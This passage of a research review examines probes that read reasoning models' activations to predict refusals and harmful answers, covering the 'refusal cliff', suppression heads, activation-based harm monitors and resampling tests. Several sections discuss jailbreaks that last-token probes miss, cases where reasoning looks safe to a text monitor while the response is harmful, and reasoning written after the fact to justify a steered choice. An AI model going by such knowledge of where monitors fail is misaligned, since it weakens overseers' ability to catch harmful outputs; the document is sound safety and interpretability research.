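In the text, Ri and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.840 to 0.948 and balanced accuracies of 0.763 to 0.878. Two of the pooled AUROCs are above the AUROC range, so it presumably describes the scores within the harmful and harmless pools. The abstract of their conference version gives slightly higher figures, an AUROC of at least 0.85 and a balanced accuracy of about 90%.

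### Does the probe predict refusal or recognise the kind of prompt?

The scores within each pool matter more than the scores on both pools combined. Models refuse harmful prompts more often than harmless ones, so a probe that only recognised harmful prompts would still predict refusal better than chance across the two pools. Within the harmful pool, where every prompt has the same harm label, such a probe would do no better than chance.

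We can estimate how much the harm label could contribute to the pooled score. If a is the share of refusals that come from the harmful pool, and b is the share of answers that do, a classifier that knows only the pool has

AUROC = ½ + (a − b)/2

Suppose GPT-OSS-20B refuses the enlarged harmless pool at the same rate as the smaller one. It would then refuse about 1,838 harmful and 3,031 harmless prompts, so 38% of the prompts it refuses would be harmful (a), compared with 15% of those it answers (b). A perfect harm detector would predict these refusals with an AUROC of only about 0.61, and the same calculation gives between 0.54 and 0.60 for the other three models. These scores are low because the models answer many harmful prompts and refuse many harmless ones. Since the prompts include all four combinations of harm and refusal in large numbers, the probe's high scores are good evidence that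 it detects something closer to the coming refusal than to the harm label.

The probe could still be detecting the kind of prompt. GPT-OSS-20B refused 58.1% of the harmless prompts from OR-Bench, 42.9% of those from FalseReject and 3.0% of those from CoCoNot. A classifier based only on which of these three collections a prompt came from would predict the model's refusals among them with an AUROC of about 0.67. The probe could have learned to do this because Ri and colleagues split the prompts at random instead of holding out whole collections. Harmful prompts also differ in how obvious the harm is, so a probe that detects degrees of harm could predict refusals well even within the harmful pool.

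The first-word control shows that the probe's score doesn't come only from the first word the model writes. For Olmo, the control's AUROC is 0.500 in every resampling, probably because the model nearly always begins with the same word. But the activation can depend on the entire prompt, and Ri and colleagues do not report a classifier trained on the prompt's text. Without that baseline, the probe's score may show only that the prompt's wording predicts the outcome, not that the outcome is already settled.

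Another possible explanation is that the probe is partly detecting the next few words. The model converts the final-layer activation of the first reasoning token into probabilities for the second, so this could happen if traces that end in refusal tend to open differently from other traces. The first-word control does not cover these later words.

*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) shows that a probe can predict the answer a model is about to mention much better than the answer it will finally give. Han and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several candidate answers and took the activation just before the model first named a wrong candidate, when it had not yet named the right one. One probe predicted the candidate the model was about to name with 96.6% accuracy, compared with 23.4% for guessing. Another predicted its final answer with 22.1% accuracy,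 compared with 18.6% for guessing. In a different test, with Qwen3-8B in thinking mode on general-knowledge questions, the final answer was much easier to read than the next mention. Because the model, task, positions and probe all changed between the tests, Han and colleagues could not identify what reversed the result. For refusals, a useful control would be to check how well the first sentence of the trace predicts the outcome.

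### How many of the prompts are clear-cut?

Ri and colleagues acknowledge that early predictability is not a fault in itself, since some prompts are clear enough to need no deliberation. The borderline prompts are the important ones, and an AUROC computed over all prompts can hide the results on them.

Suppose a share b of both the refused and the answered prompts is borderline, and the probe can only guess on these. Suppose also that it ranks all the clear refusals above the borderline prompts and all the clear answers below them. It then makes mistakes only when it compares two borderline prompts, so

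AUROC = 1 − b²/2

balanced accuracy = 1 − b/2

With b = 0.4, the AUROC is 0.92 even though the probe has no information about 40% of the prompts. Balanced accuracy, at 0.80, shows the problem more clearly. In this simplified model, the reported balanced accuracies of 0.763 to 0.878 would correspond to guessing on between 24% and 47% of prompts. Real scores don't divide so neatly, but the early signal could be very strong on average and still leave a lot for the reasoning to determine.

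Training also affects how readable the outcome is at the first token. Ri and colleagues measured this again after applying several safety training methods to reasoning models. The AUROC fell by 0.11 on average when the training used reasoning traces from an external source, but it stayed about the same when the training used the model's own traces.

### Where the signal appears in the prompt

The first reasoning token comes after the model has processed the whole prompt, so the information must have built up somewhere before it. Ri and colleagues looked for it with probes and with a version of the Fisher ratio, which compares the distance between two groups with the spread inside them:

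J(t) = ‖μ_R(t) − μ_C(t)‖² / tr Σ_W(t)

The vectors μ_R(t) and μ_C(t) are the mean activations for refused and answered prompts, and tr Σ_W(t) is the variance within the two groups, summed over all coordinates. Apart from the standardised coordinates, the ratio is the signal-to-noise ratio that Bhattarai and Alhanai compared with steerability, so a low value does not rule out an accurate probe. During the reasoning, the ratio starts high, falls and recovers at the end.

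Ri and colleagues trained a separate probe at each of 20 evenly spaced positions in the prompt, excluding the fixed text of the chat template. The signal was weak over most of the prompt and rose sharply near its end. This pattern held for all four models and both pools, whether measured by Fisher ratio, AUROC or balanced accuracy, though AUROC and balanced accuracy also rose slightly before the jump. Ri and colleagues interpret the sharp rise as the outcome consolidating late in the prompt and then carrying over into the written reasoning.

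Some of the rise would occur in any language model, because an activation depends only on the text up to that position. After "How do I kill", the prompt could still become a programming question or a plan for murder. The evenly spaced positions also fall on different kinds of words in different prompts. A probe at the halfway point must use the same direction for a noun in one prompt and a comma in another, while the ends of prompts are more alike.

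The middle of a prompt can contain evidence of harm even when average readings there are weak. *Before the Last Token* examines probes that read only the final token in three chat models. The probes were trained on plainly harmful and harmless prompts. They caught most plainly harmful prompts but missed many jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round the model's safety training. In those jailbreaks, a probe could find evidence of harm at earlier tokens, spread over the user's text.

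### Harm at the end of the prompt, layer by layer

Ri and colleagues label refusals, so their results don't directly show how readable harmfulness is before the reasoning. In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026) trained a detector, HERALD, to predict whether a prompt is harmful. It reads the last token of the prompt at every layer, whereas Ri and colleagues followed the signal across tokens.

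At each layer l, they computed a direction

v_l ∝ S_W⁻¹(μ_harm − μ_safe)

where S_W describes how activations vary within the harmful and the safe group. Without S_W⁻¹, this would be the difference in means. Including it turns the direction away from variation that has nothing to do with the label, much as logistic regression does. The reading at that layer is the cosine between the activation and v_l. In Llama-3.1-8B, the readings for harmful prompts stayed near zero for about eight layers, then rose steadily to 0.4 or more. For harmless prompts they stayed flat or fluctuated. HERALD summarises this curve in seven numbers, such as its final height and the layer at which it first passes a threshold, and a very small network classifies them.

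Mohammad and Bayazıt measured performance with F1, which combines precision P, the share of flagged prompts that are harmful, with recall R, the share of harmful prompts that the detector flags:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

On Qwen3-8B, a detector that reads the model's activations averaged 84.7 out of 100 across eight datasets, ranging from 62.7 on ToxicChat to 98.6 on HarmBench. Each score is the average of the scores for the harmful and harmless classes. The better of two simpler detectors that also read activations averaged 81.9, and the averages of four separate guard models ranged from 71.4 to 87.8.

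The WildJailbreak result is the most interesting because Ri and colleagues used prompts from the same source. HERALD scored 92.1 on WildJailbreak with Qwen3-8B, but Ri and colleagues found that the same model answered 85.7% of the harmful WildJailbreak prompts. If the two samples are comparable, Qwen3-8B must have often answered requests whose harmfulness was readable before it wrote anything. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in ordinary chat models, which don't reason first. HERALD's score may be somewhat inflated, because its training data, WildGuardMix, comes from many of the same researchers as WildJailbreak and probably has a similar style.

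### Early answers on other tasks

Probes can also predict choices other than refusal. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used a probe to predict whether a reasoning model would call an external tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning tokens. Steering the model along the probe's direction reversed the choice in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test. When the choice changed, the written reasoning often justified the new choice.

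How early a model's final answer can be predicted depends heavily on the difficulty of the question. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, on multiple-choice questions. They compared three ways of predicting the final answer from an unfinished reasoning trace: applying a probe to the activations, making the model answer immediately, and asking another language model to read the text so far. On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, the probe and the forced answer were highly accurate from the start, long before the text revealed the answer. On GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually.

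Boppana and colleagues found that, for DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux, the probe was at least 90% confident from the first step to the last in 215 of 522 traces. Probes could read the answer earlier in larger models. The probe for the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, started near chance on the same questions, so a question that is easy for one model may require reasoning from another.

These probes were more complex than the one Ri and colleagues used. A linear probe on a single token performed near chance at every layer, and only attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token so far, could predict the answer. The extra complexity may have been necessary because the letter of the correct answer depends on the arbitrary order of the options, whereas refusal means the same thing for every prompt.

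An early answer can also be wrong and remain unchanged after reasoning. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away to wash the car. The model recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs, and thinking mode barely helped, though it produced 9 of the 10 correct answers. Jo then used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. At the start of the model's turn, the oracle read "walk" in 6 of the 16 tested runs (38%) that ended with that answer, compared with 17% of readings on unrelated text. This is weak evidence of an early commitment. The readings were clearer just before the answer, where the oracle read "walk" in 15 of 22 runs, including 5 of the 6 that ended with "drive".

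In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) compared how well a probe could read a model's answer before any reasoning with how much the reasoning helped. They tested five chat models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on four kinds of yes-or-no questions. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and they fitted a difference-in-means probe to the activations at the colon. The table averages their results over the five models.

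| Task | AUROC before the reasoning | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.996 | 78.4% | 79.6% |
| Judging social behaviour | 0.996 | 85.8% | 85.6% |
| Judging statements about sport | 0.910 | 72.2% | 81.5% |
| Logical deduction | 0.748 | 68.6% | 78.2% |

Answers were easiest to read early on the two tasks where reasoning hardly helped. But within logical deduction, the pattern was reversed across models. Gemma 2 9B gained 24 points from reasoning and had the highest early AUROC, 0.878, while Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and had the lowest, 0.688. A high early AUROC is therefore not a reliable sign that reasoning does little to help a particular model.

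Cox and colleagues also steered along the probe's direction while the models wrote. This changed answers more often than steering along random directions of the same length. They steered during the answer as well as the reasoning, so the effect may not show that they altered an early commitment. In a reasoning model, the probe had some success, but steering changed few answers.

In another experiment, replacing the models' written reasoning with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of their answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Replacing it with misleading reasoning changed more than half of each model's answers about anachronisms, even though those answers could be read almost perfectly before the reasoning began.

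## How does the signal change while the model reasons?

Most of the readings in the previous section come from one moment near the end of the prompt. To follow a signal through the reasoning, researchers apply the same probe after every token:

s_t = w · x_t + b, for t = 1, 2, …, T

Here x_t is the activation at token t, and the probe's w and b stay fixed. The readings for one trace form a curve. Researchers rescale these curves and average them over many traces.

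### One probe at many positions

Such a curve is easy to interpret only if the probe measures the same thing at every token. Activations depend on much besides the request, such as which word the token is and how far into the text it comes. Suppose that x_t = c_t + p_t, where c_t depends on the request and p_t only on the position. The score is then

s_t = w · c_t + w · p_t + b

If every training example comes from the same position, w · p_t is constant and the offset b absorbs it. At other positions w · p_t may differ, which shifts every request's score by the same amount. Comparing harmful with harmless requests at the same position removes this shift.

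The comparison is useful only if w picks up the same information at each position. Zhao and colleagues found that activations cluster by harmfulness at the end of the request but by the model's response a few tokens later. A direction that tracks refusal at one token could therefore track harm at another, and the curve wouldn't show the change.

A token's position in the reasoning trace can also affect the direction. Chacón Menke, Phan and Kamioka (2025), in *Annotating the Chain-of-Thought*, had a language model label more than 50,000 sentences from reasoning traces with 20 behaviours, such as stating a legal concern. For each behaviour, they computed the difference in mean activation between sentences with and without it. They then compared these vectors with the activations at every token of new traces from R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. The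 vector for flagging a prompt as harmful matched the first few tokens even when the user wanted a gift for a ten-year-old girl. The match then faded, and the same happened with other safe prompts.

Chacón Menke and colleagues suggest that the model may screen every request at the start. The vector may also partly encode being near the beginning of a trace, if sentences that flag a prompt mostly come early. A vector built only from early sentences, some of which flag the prompt and some of which don't, would help decide between these explanations.

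### The refusal cliff

The best-known curve of this kind comes from Yin and colleagues. They trained a logistic regression to predict refusal from the last-layer activation at the final token of the template that closes the reasoning. The training examples were AdvBench prompts that the model had refused and harmless UltraChat prompts that it had answered helpfully. They identified refusals by phrases such as "I'm sorry" in the first 32 tokens of the response. With 256 examples, the probe was more than 95% accurate on held-out data, and it also did well on JailbreakBench prompts. They then applied the probe to every earlier token.

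In models that often gave harmful answers, the average score on harmful prompts rose gradually, levelled off, and then dropped abruptly over the last few tokens. This drop, which Yin and colleagues call the *refusal cliff*, was larger in deeper layers. Before the cliff, the score was about as high as in better-aligned versions of the same models. Phi-4-Reasoning and the thinking version of Qwen3 did better on the safety tests and had little or no cliff. In such models, the score could rise at the end.

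Yin and colleagues conclude that the poorly aligned models recognise the harm and intend to refuse, but that something suppresses this intention just before the response. On this view, developers only have to stop the suppression to make the models behave safely.

### A lost refusal or a misread plateau?

The probe's training data allow another explanation. The refused prompts were all harmful and the answered ones all harmless, so the data included no harmful prompts that the model answers, which are the cases where the cliff appears. AdvBench and UltraChat also differ in style, but style alone can't explain why the score changes during the trace, since the prompt stays the same.

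The position of the training examples also matters. The probe was trained only on the last template token, at the bottom of the cliff, so the plateau consists of positions it was not trained on. At the bottom, it correctly gives low scores to harmful requests that the model goes on to answer. On the plateau, it may instead be detecting harm in a trace that discusses a dangerous request, and it may detect refusal only at the end. In that case, the drop in score does not show that the model lost an intention to refuse, because the plateau scores did not measure that intention.

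The plateau was about equally high in models that usually comply and in their better-aligned relatives. We would expect this if the plateau reflects a harm signal, since both kinds of model were given the same harmful prompts. If it reflects an intention to refuse, that intention could also be equally strong in both, but then the plateau's height wouldn't help predict which models refuse.

Yin and colleagues also cut the reasoning short and made the models answer immediately. The models refused more often, and the cliff was smaller. This supports the idea that the models could have refused earlier. But it also means the chance of refusal falls as the reasoning gets longer, while the plateau stays level. If the plateau measured the model's current readiness to refuse, it should fall too.

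Yin and colleagues report that the cliff occurs for harmful requests but not for benign ones. The closing template is the same for every request, so its wording alone doesn't explain the cliff. The evidence that the models register harm during the reasoning is fairly good, but the evidence that they intend to refuse is weaker. One could test for an intention by taking harmful requests that a single model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers, and training a new probe in the middle of the trace to tell the two outcomes apart.

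### What the attention heads add

The closing template has almost no content of its own, so whatever changes the reading there must come from earlier tokens, through attention. Yin and colleagues therefore looked for the attention heads responsible. For each head, they took the vector Δ that it adds to the residual stream at the cliff and gave it to the probe by itself:

head's score = w · Δ + b

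The offset b is the same for every head, so the ranking depends only on w · Δ. Most heads had little effect on the score. A few, mainly in deeper layers, lowered it substantially, and the researchers named these *refusal suppression heads*.

This calculation covers only what a head adds directly to the probe's direction, not its effects through later layers. Rankings based on probes can also miss the heads that matter, as Yan and Yao found for insecure code, so the result needed support from an intervention.

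Yin and colleagues switched off the heads with the most negative scores by setting their output to zero, and rescaled the result to keep the text coherent. Switching off 10% of the heads more than doubled the refusal score. Switching off 3%, or about 31 heads in a model with the layout of Llama-3.1-8B, reduced the share of harmful responses to below 10%.

The heads clearly affect the response as well as the probe's reading, which is good evidence that the direction is related to behaviour at the position where the researchers trained it. The experiment also shows that the models can still avoid a harmful answer at the end of the reasoning, after a trace that would normally lead to one. It is much weaker evidence about the plateau, because the heads were chosen for their effect at the cliff. Heads that promote answering would produce the same result whether they override an intention to refuse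 or simply help produce an answer.

Yin and colleagues do not report ablating an equal number of random heads, so some of the reduction could come from general damage. The measure is the share of harmful responses, so a garbled or vague response would also count as a success. They acknowledge that ablation can harm performance on other tasks, and avoided generating text with 10% of the heads ablated because generation might collapse. Tests on harmless requests would show whether the ablated models had become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones or only more likely to refuse.

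The researchers also used the cliff to choose training data. They ranked about 40,000 safety examples by the drop from the plateau to the final score, then fine-tuned two models on the 700 with the largest drops. The table gives the share of harmful responses.

| Training data | JailbreakBench, 8B model | JailbreakBench, 7B model | WildJailbreak, 8B model | WildJailbreak, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
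| None | 32.0% | 31.2% | 19.0% | 38.0% |
| All examples | 2.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| 5,600 chosen by a safety classifier | 4.0% | 1.5% | 6.5% | 1.8% |
| 700 with the largest cliff | 5.0% | 3.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |

The method clearly needs few examples. It is uncertain whether using the cliff to select them is the reason, because none of the baselines uses 700 randomly selected examples. Any few hundred safety examples might have been enough.

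### Separation can rise while the score falls

In all four models that Ri and colleagues tested, the Fisher ratio was high at the first reasoning token, fell during the body of the trace and rose again at the end. They call this U shape the *refusal valley*. The rise at the end may not conflict with the cliff, because the Fisher curve stops just before the closing template, while the refusal score of Yin and colleagues collapses over the template itself.

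The two curves measure different things. The Fisher ratio compares the distance between refused and answered prompts with the spread within each group, and the researchers computed new averages at every position. The refusal score is an average over harmful prompts, most of which a poorly aligned model answers, along one fixed direction. If q is the share of these prompts that the model refuses, and m_R and m_C are the average scores of the refused and answered ones, then

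average score = q · m_R + (1 − q) · m_C

but the separation depends on m_R − m_C. Some invented scores show how these can move in opposite directions.

| | Middle of the trace | End of the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Refused prompts, m_R | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Answered prompts, m_C | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| Gap between them | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| Average score if the model refuses 20% | 0.81 | 0.31 |
| Average score if the model refuses 90% | 0.845 | 0.87 |

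The gap grows from 0.05 to 0.80, while the average for the model that refuses 20% drops sharply, forming a cliff. The model that refuses 90% has the same scores within each group, but its average rises slightly. A probe that becomes informative about the outcome only near the end would therefore show a cliff in unsafe models and none in safe ones, even if both worked in the same way. Phi-4-Reasoning fits this account, since it has a U-shaped Fisher curve but little or no cliff.

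The valley also needs cautious interpretation, because a lower ratio in the middle may mean that the two groups have moved closer together or that activations vary more within each group. For example, if the squared distance stays at 4 while the total variance rises from 8 to 40, the ratio falls from 0.5 to 0.1. Such an increase in variance is likely in the middle of a trace because, as in a prompt, the words at a given relative position probably vary more there than at either end.

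When Ri and colleagues generated new continuations from partial traces, the outcome rarely changed after about the first fifth of the trace. The valley therefore doesn't show that the outcome becomes undecided again during the reasoning.

### Pooling over the trace

If single readings depend so much on the token, combining them may work better. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) combined activations from the prompt and the reasoning to predict whether the WildGuard classifier would classify the final response as harmful. They tested seven reasoning models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma-4 families.

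Their main probe is larger than a linear one, with 46 to 86 million parameters. At each of several layers, a small network φ converts every activation into a new vector. The probe then keeps the highest value that each coordinate has reached so far, an operation called max-pooling, and computes a score from the result:

u_t = max(φ(x₁), …, φ(x_t)), coordinate by coordinate

s_t = w · u_t + b

The score can fall even though the coordinates of u_t never do. For example, if w = (1, −1) and u_t goes from (2, 0) to (2, 3), the score drops from 2 to −1. A final step combines the scores from the different layers into a probability, and the sequence of these probabilities is called a *probe trajectory*.

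Chrabąszcz and colleagues compared max-pooling to a running average and to a probe that reads only the last token. They also tried four kinds of training data. The table shows AUROCs multiplied by 100 and averaged over the seven models.

| Training data | Last token | Average pooling | Max-pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing conversations, placed in a fixed template | 70.5 | 93.1 | 92.1 |
| Existing responses only, in a similar template | 53.3 | 84.4 | 87.8 |
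| Existing conversations in the model's chat format | 78.7 | 92.4 | 94.0 |
| The model's own reasoning traces | 85.5 | 95.4 | 96.0 |
| All four | 72.0 | 91.3 | 92.5 |

Last-token readings did worse than both kinds of pooling in every combination of model and training data. They were also unstable, changing by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next on a scale from 0 to 1. The smooth plateau of a refusal cliff is an average over many prompts, and the curves for individual prompts may fluctuate just as much.

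The gap between 72.0 and 92.5 overstates the effect of pooling, though, because the last-token probe was a simpler classifier than the max-pooled one. Average pooling used the same kind of classifier as the last-token probe, so the fairer comparison is 72.0 with 91.3, which is still a large difference. The training position also matters, because the templates end with "The above content is", and a last-token probe trained on them learns from a token unlike any at the end of a reasoning trace. When trained on the model's own traces, which match the test data, the last-token probe reached 85.5.

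Pooling makes a probe better at prediction but less suitable for studying how the signal changes. A strong signal in the prompt can remain the maximum until the end, even if the model's activations change afterwards. A sudden change over the last few tokens, like the refusal cliff, might hardly affect the maximum or the running average.

Chrabąszcz and colleagues used three other language models as baselines, giving them the written reasoning and asking whether the response would be harmful. These models had average AUROCs between 76.6 and 82.2, better than the last-token probes overall but much worse than the pooled ones. The comparison isn't purely between text and activations, because these models received no training examples and did not see the user's request, while the probes learned from labelled data and read the activations for the request as well.

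### What the shape of a trajectory adds

Chrabąszcz and colleagues then summarised each trajectory in 55 numbers, such as its final value, its slope and its largest drop, and trained a second classifier on them. They tested it on 112 combinations of model, training data and test data. Its average gain in AUROC over the probe's final score was 21.7 points when that score's AUROC was below 70, 6.8 points when it was between 70 and 80, and zero when it was above 80.

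The shape of the trajectory therefore seems most useful when the probe generalises badly. But the second classifier also learned from labels of the model's actual behaviour, which explains part of the gain. For Gemma-4-12B on the Aegis dataset, the probe's AUROC was 30.7, so it mostly ranked harmful responses below harmless ones. Reversing the ranking would have given 69.3. The second classifier reached 80.2, so only about 11 of its 50 points of improvement go beyond reversing the ranking.

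In 3% to 12% of cases, depending on the model and dataset, WildGuard classified the reasoning as safe but the response was harmful. A monitor that reads only the text is most likely to fail on these cases. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of safe responses, the probe's final score caught 38.4% of 508 such cases and the trajectory classifier caught 42.1%, a difference of about 19 cases that is not statistically significant. Reading the activations helps, but both methods missed more than half of the cases.

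A mismatch between reasoning and response can also occur without the model hiding anything. In one example, a user asked for ideas for prank calls. In its reasoning, the model repeatedly mentioned keeping the ideas harmless, but its response suggested pretending to be a stranded hiker who needs help. The model may have meant to suggest a harmless prank and chosen a bad one. A probe can't detect a harmful detail until the activations contain some sign of it.

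### How much of the trace does a prediction need?

The trajectory classifier also gives an estimate of how much the reasoning adds. Its average AUROC for harmful responses was 90.6 with the prompt and the first 5% of the trace, 91.4 with a quarter of the trace, 93.1 with half and 94.4 with all of it. The median trace was about 592 tokens long, so 5% is typically around 30 tokens. Most of the predictive information was available almost at once, and the rest of the reasoning added 3.8 points.

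Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, found that the rest of the trace matters more. They studied five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters that had learned to reason from examples, without further safety training. They cut each trace after every sentence, had the model respond from that point, and labelled the response as safe or unsafe. They used a logistic regression to predict the label from the last-layer activation at the end of the sentence. All the requests were harmful, so a probe could not succeed just by separating harmful requests from harmless ones.

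They measured performance with F1, treating safe responses as the positive class. For s1.1-7B on the StrongReject collection, the probe scored 69.1. GPT-4.1-nano, which read the text of the reasoning, scored 52.1, and a classifier trained to detect harmful content scored 51.8. The researchers compare these scores with a baseline of 27.0, from guessing "safe" as often as safe responses occur. But a classifier that always answers "safe" does better. Its recall is 1 and its precision is 0.27, so

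F1 = (2 × 0.27 × 1) / (0.27 + 1) ≈ 0.43, or 43 out of 100

Against this baseline, the text monitors were only slightly useful.

Seven computer science graduate students also tried the task on a smaller set of 60 examples. After training on 100 examples, the probe did better than all of them. It also did better than GPT-4.1 with the same 100 examples in its prompt, so the probe's lead over text monitors doesn't come only from having labelled data. The students who had studied the labelled examples did worse than those who hadn't. In interviews, they said they had relied on misleading cues such as the length of the reasoning.

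The probe's lead was less clear in the two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. It had the highest F1 in both, but Chan and colleagues found that the best text classifier had a higher area under the precision–recall curve, which does not depend on a threshold. The classifier scored 53.2 against the probe's 52.7 in one model and 61.1 against 54.2 in the other. Some of the probe's F1 advantage in these models may therefore come from a better threshold rather than better information.

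To test early prediction, Chan and colleagues applied the probe to part of a trace and compared its prediction with the response the model gave after the whole trace. F1 rose steadily from about 50 with none of the reasoning to between 75 and 80 with all of it. The starting value is not far above the 43 that always answering "safe" would score, if safe responses were about as common in this test. In these models, then, much of the signal the probe could detect by the end of the trace appeared only during the reasoning.

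This contrasts with the high scores of Ri and colleagues' first-token probe. The results may differ because of the models, the prompts or the measure of accuracy. The training position may also matter, because Chan and colleagues trained their probe to predict the response that comes directly after the reasoning it is given. A probe trained and tested at the start might have found more information there.

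However, training for early prediction did not help in another of their experiments. Separate probes, each trained to predict the response a given number of sentences ahead, did worse than the probe trained only to predict the immediate response. Chan and colleagues infer that the outcome is often settled early, because a probe for the immediate response can predict the final one only if the two usually agree. The immediate response may also be an easier label to learn from, since chance events later in the trace can't affect it. Even the specialised probes needed a good part of the reasoning. When predicting 50 sentences ahead, they scored 35 to 40 after five sentences or fewer and 50 to 60 after 30 to 40 sentences.

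### When an inserted step changes the signal

A change in the signal during reasoning may reflect a change in what the model will do, or only the words it has just written. Li, Damianou and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these cases in *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* by changing the reasoning and tracking the signal afterwards. Their method, Concept Walk, averages the activations over the tokens of each reasoning step and computes the cosine similarity between that average and a safety direction.

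Li and colleagues applied it to Qwen3-4B with requests to a music assistant. The safety direction was the difference between the mean activations for unsafe and safe requests. Like Arditi and colleagues, they chose the candidate direction whose removal best stopped refusals, so it may represent refusal as much as safety. They computed the direction with the model's reasoning mode off and then applied it to reasoning traces. They acknowledge that the representation might differ between the two modes.

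The researchers inserted a flawed step halfway through each trace. For harmless requests, the step began, "This is a violative request. Therefore, I should not answer." They called a case *hard* if the step affected the final response and *easy* if it did not. The safety reading shifted in both kinds of case, but it stayed different for many steps in hard cases and soon returned to its earlier course in easy ones.

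For example, when given a harmless request for classic rock songs, the model followed the inserted step with reasoning about why it must not answer, and its response changed. When given another harmless request, for a bar-crawl playlist, it instead noted that a playlist is a common request and concluded that it was safe to proceed.

Li and colleagues sorted the cases by whether the inserted step changed the response. They interpret the lasting shift as a sign that the model uses its written reasoning, and the brief one as a sign that it mostly does not. But if the step changed the response, the rest of the trace will usually discuss refusing, and that text will affect the signal along a direction related to refusal. The sorting therefore nearly guarantees the lasting shift. A stronger test would measure the shift first and then check whether its duration predicts the response in new cases.

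In the easy cases, the reading rose after the inserted step but the model still answered, so a temporary rise in the safety signal is poor evidence that a refusal is coming. Useful reasoning should also correct false steps. In the bar-crawl trace, the model recovered by checking what the user had asked for, so "decorative" is a doubtful description of that trace. The main results cover only harmless requests, and Li and colleagues advise caution about the results for harmful requests because few of those requests remained after filtering.

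## Does the written reasoning change the decision?

A language model samples each token from a probability distribution, so the same request can produce different reasoning traces, and sometimes the model refuses on one run and answers on the next. In a resampling test, an experimenter runs the model many times with only the prompt fixed, then with some or all of the reasoning fixed as well, and compares how much the outcomes vary. These tests don't use a probe, so they don't depend on interpreting what a direction represents.

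### Fixing the whole trace

Yamaguchi and colleagues ran such a test on four open reasoning models. Qwen3-8B and two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, one based on Llama and one on Qwen, had learned to reason by imitating a larger model. The fourth, GPT-OSS-20B, had also been trained with reinforcement learning to reason about safety rules. The researchers took 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts from five collections and added 500 borderline ones for this test. Each model wrote five traces per prompt and five responses per trace.

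A grading model, which did not see the reasoning, scored each response:

score = (1 − refusal) × (specificity + convincingness) / 2

Refusal is 0 or 1, and the two ratings run from 0 to 1, so a refusal scores 0 and detailed, convincing help scores 1. The researchers computed the standard deviation of the scores twice, once over all the responses to a prompt and once over the responses from each trace. If all the responses from one trace score 0 and all those from another score 1, the standard deviation is 0.5 for the prompt, the highest possible value, but 0 within each trace. The table shows averages over the prompts.

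| Model | Average score | Standard deviation, prompt fixed | Standard deviation, prompt and trace fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Some of this drop would appear even if the traces had no influence, because the second measure uses groups of only five responses, one group per trace. Suppose 24 of the 25 responses to a prompt score 0 and one scores 1. The standard deviation is 0.20 for the whole set. Within traces, it is 0.40 for one group and 0 for the other four, which averages to 0.08, about 60% lower. The drops of 38% to 49% in the first three models are therefore weaker evidence that the traces matter than they look, but the 93% drop in GPT-OSS-20B is too large to explain this way.

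Individual prompts give clearer evidence. One prompt asked GPT-OSS-20B for a social media post arguing that surrogacy should be banned. Ten responses from each of five reasoning traces had average scores of 1.00, 0.95, 0, 0 and 0. Scores barely varied within a trace, so the outcome depended on which trace the model had written. All four models had some prompts like this.

But a complete trace often ends by stating what the model will do, so it is unsurprising that the response follows it. To find where in the trace the outcome forms, the experimenter has to hold only part of the trace fixed.

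### One sentence at a time

Yamaguchi and colleagues did this for two of the models, drawing 32 prompts for each from those where the trace clearly mattered. The scores for each prompt had to have a standard deviation of at least 0.43 overall and at most 0.03 on average within a trace. The researchers kept the first sentence of a trace, had the model write the rest of the reasoning and a response ten times, and measured how much the scores varied. They then repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on.

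In the distilled Llama model, the variation dropped sharply near the beginning of the trace, often after a single sentence. In GPT-OSS-20B, it decreased gradually throughout.

The researchers then supplied the distilled model's opening sentences as reasoning and generated 15 responses for each. For one harmful request, five openings that said nearly the same thing gave average scores of 0.00, 0.07, 0.18, 0.87 and 0.98. The same sentences had broadly similar effects on the other model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, though the one that scored 0.18 in the first model scored 0.58 in the second. Both models may have learned from DeepSeek-R1 that certain openings lead to certain outcomes, but the researchers did not test DeepSeek-R1 itself.

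The written reasoning clearly affects the outcome here, but it's hard to call this deliberation, because the openings contain no argument for or against answering and small differences in wording determine the result. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) also found in *Beyond a Single Direction* that the written trace reinforces refusal in the distilled Llama model.

The gradual change in GPT-OSS-20B looks more like deliberation, and its training to reason about safety rules could explain it. But the two models also differ in size and were tested on different prompts. Most of the published examples for the Llama model are plainly harmful, such as a request for help with identity theft. Those for GPT-OSS-20B include the surrogacy post and a question about which phrases might unintentionally trigger thoughts of self-harm. Any model may take longer to reach a decision on questions like these.

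### Answering from an unfinished trace

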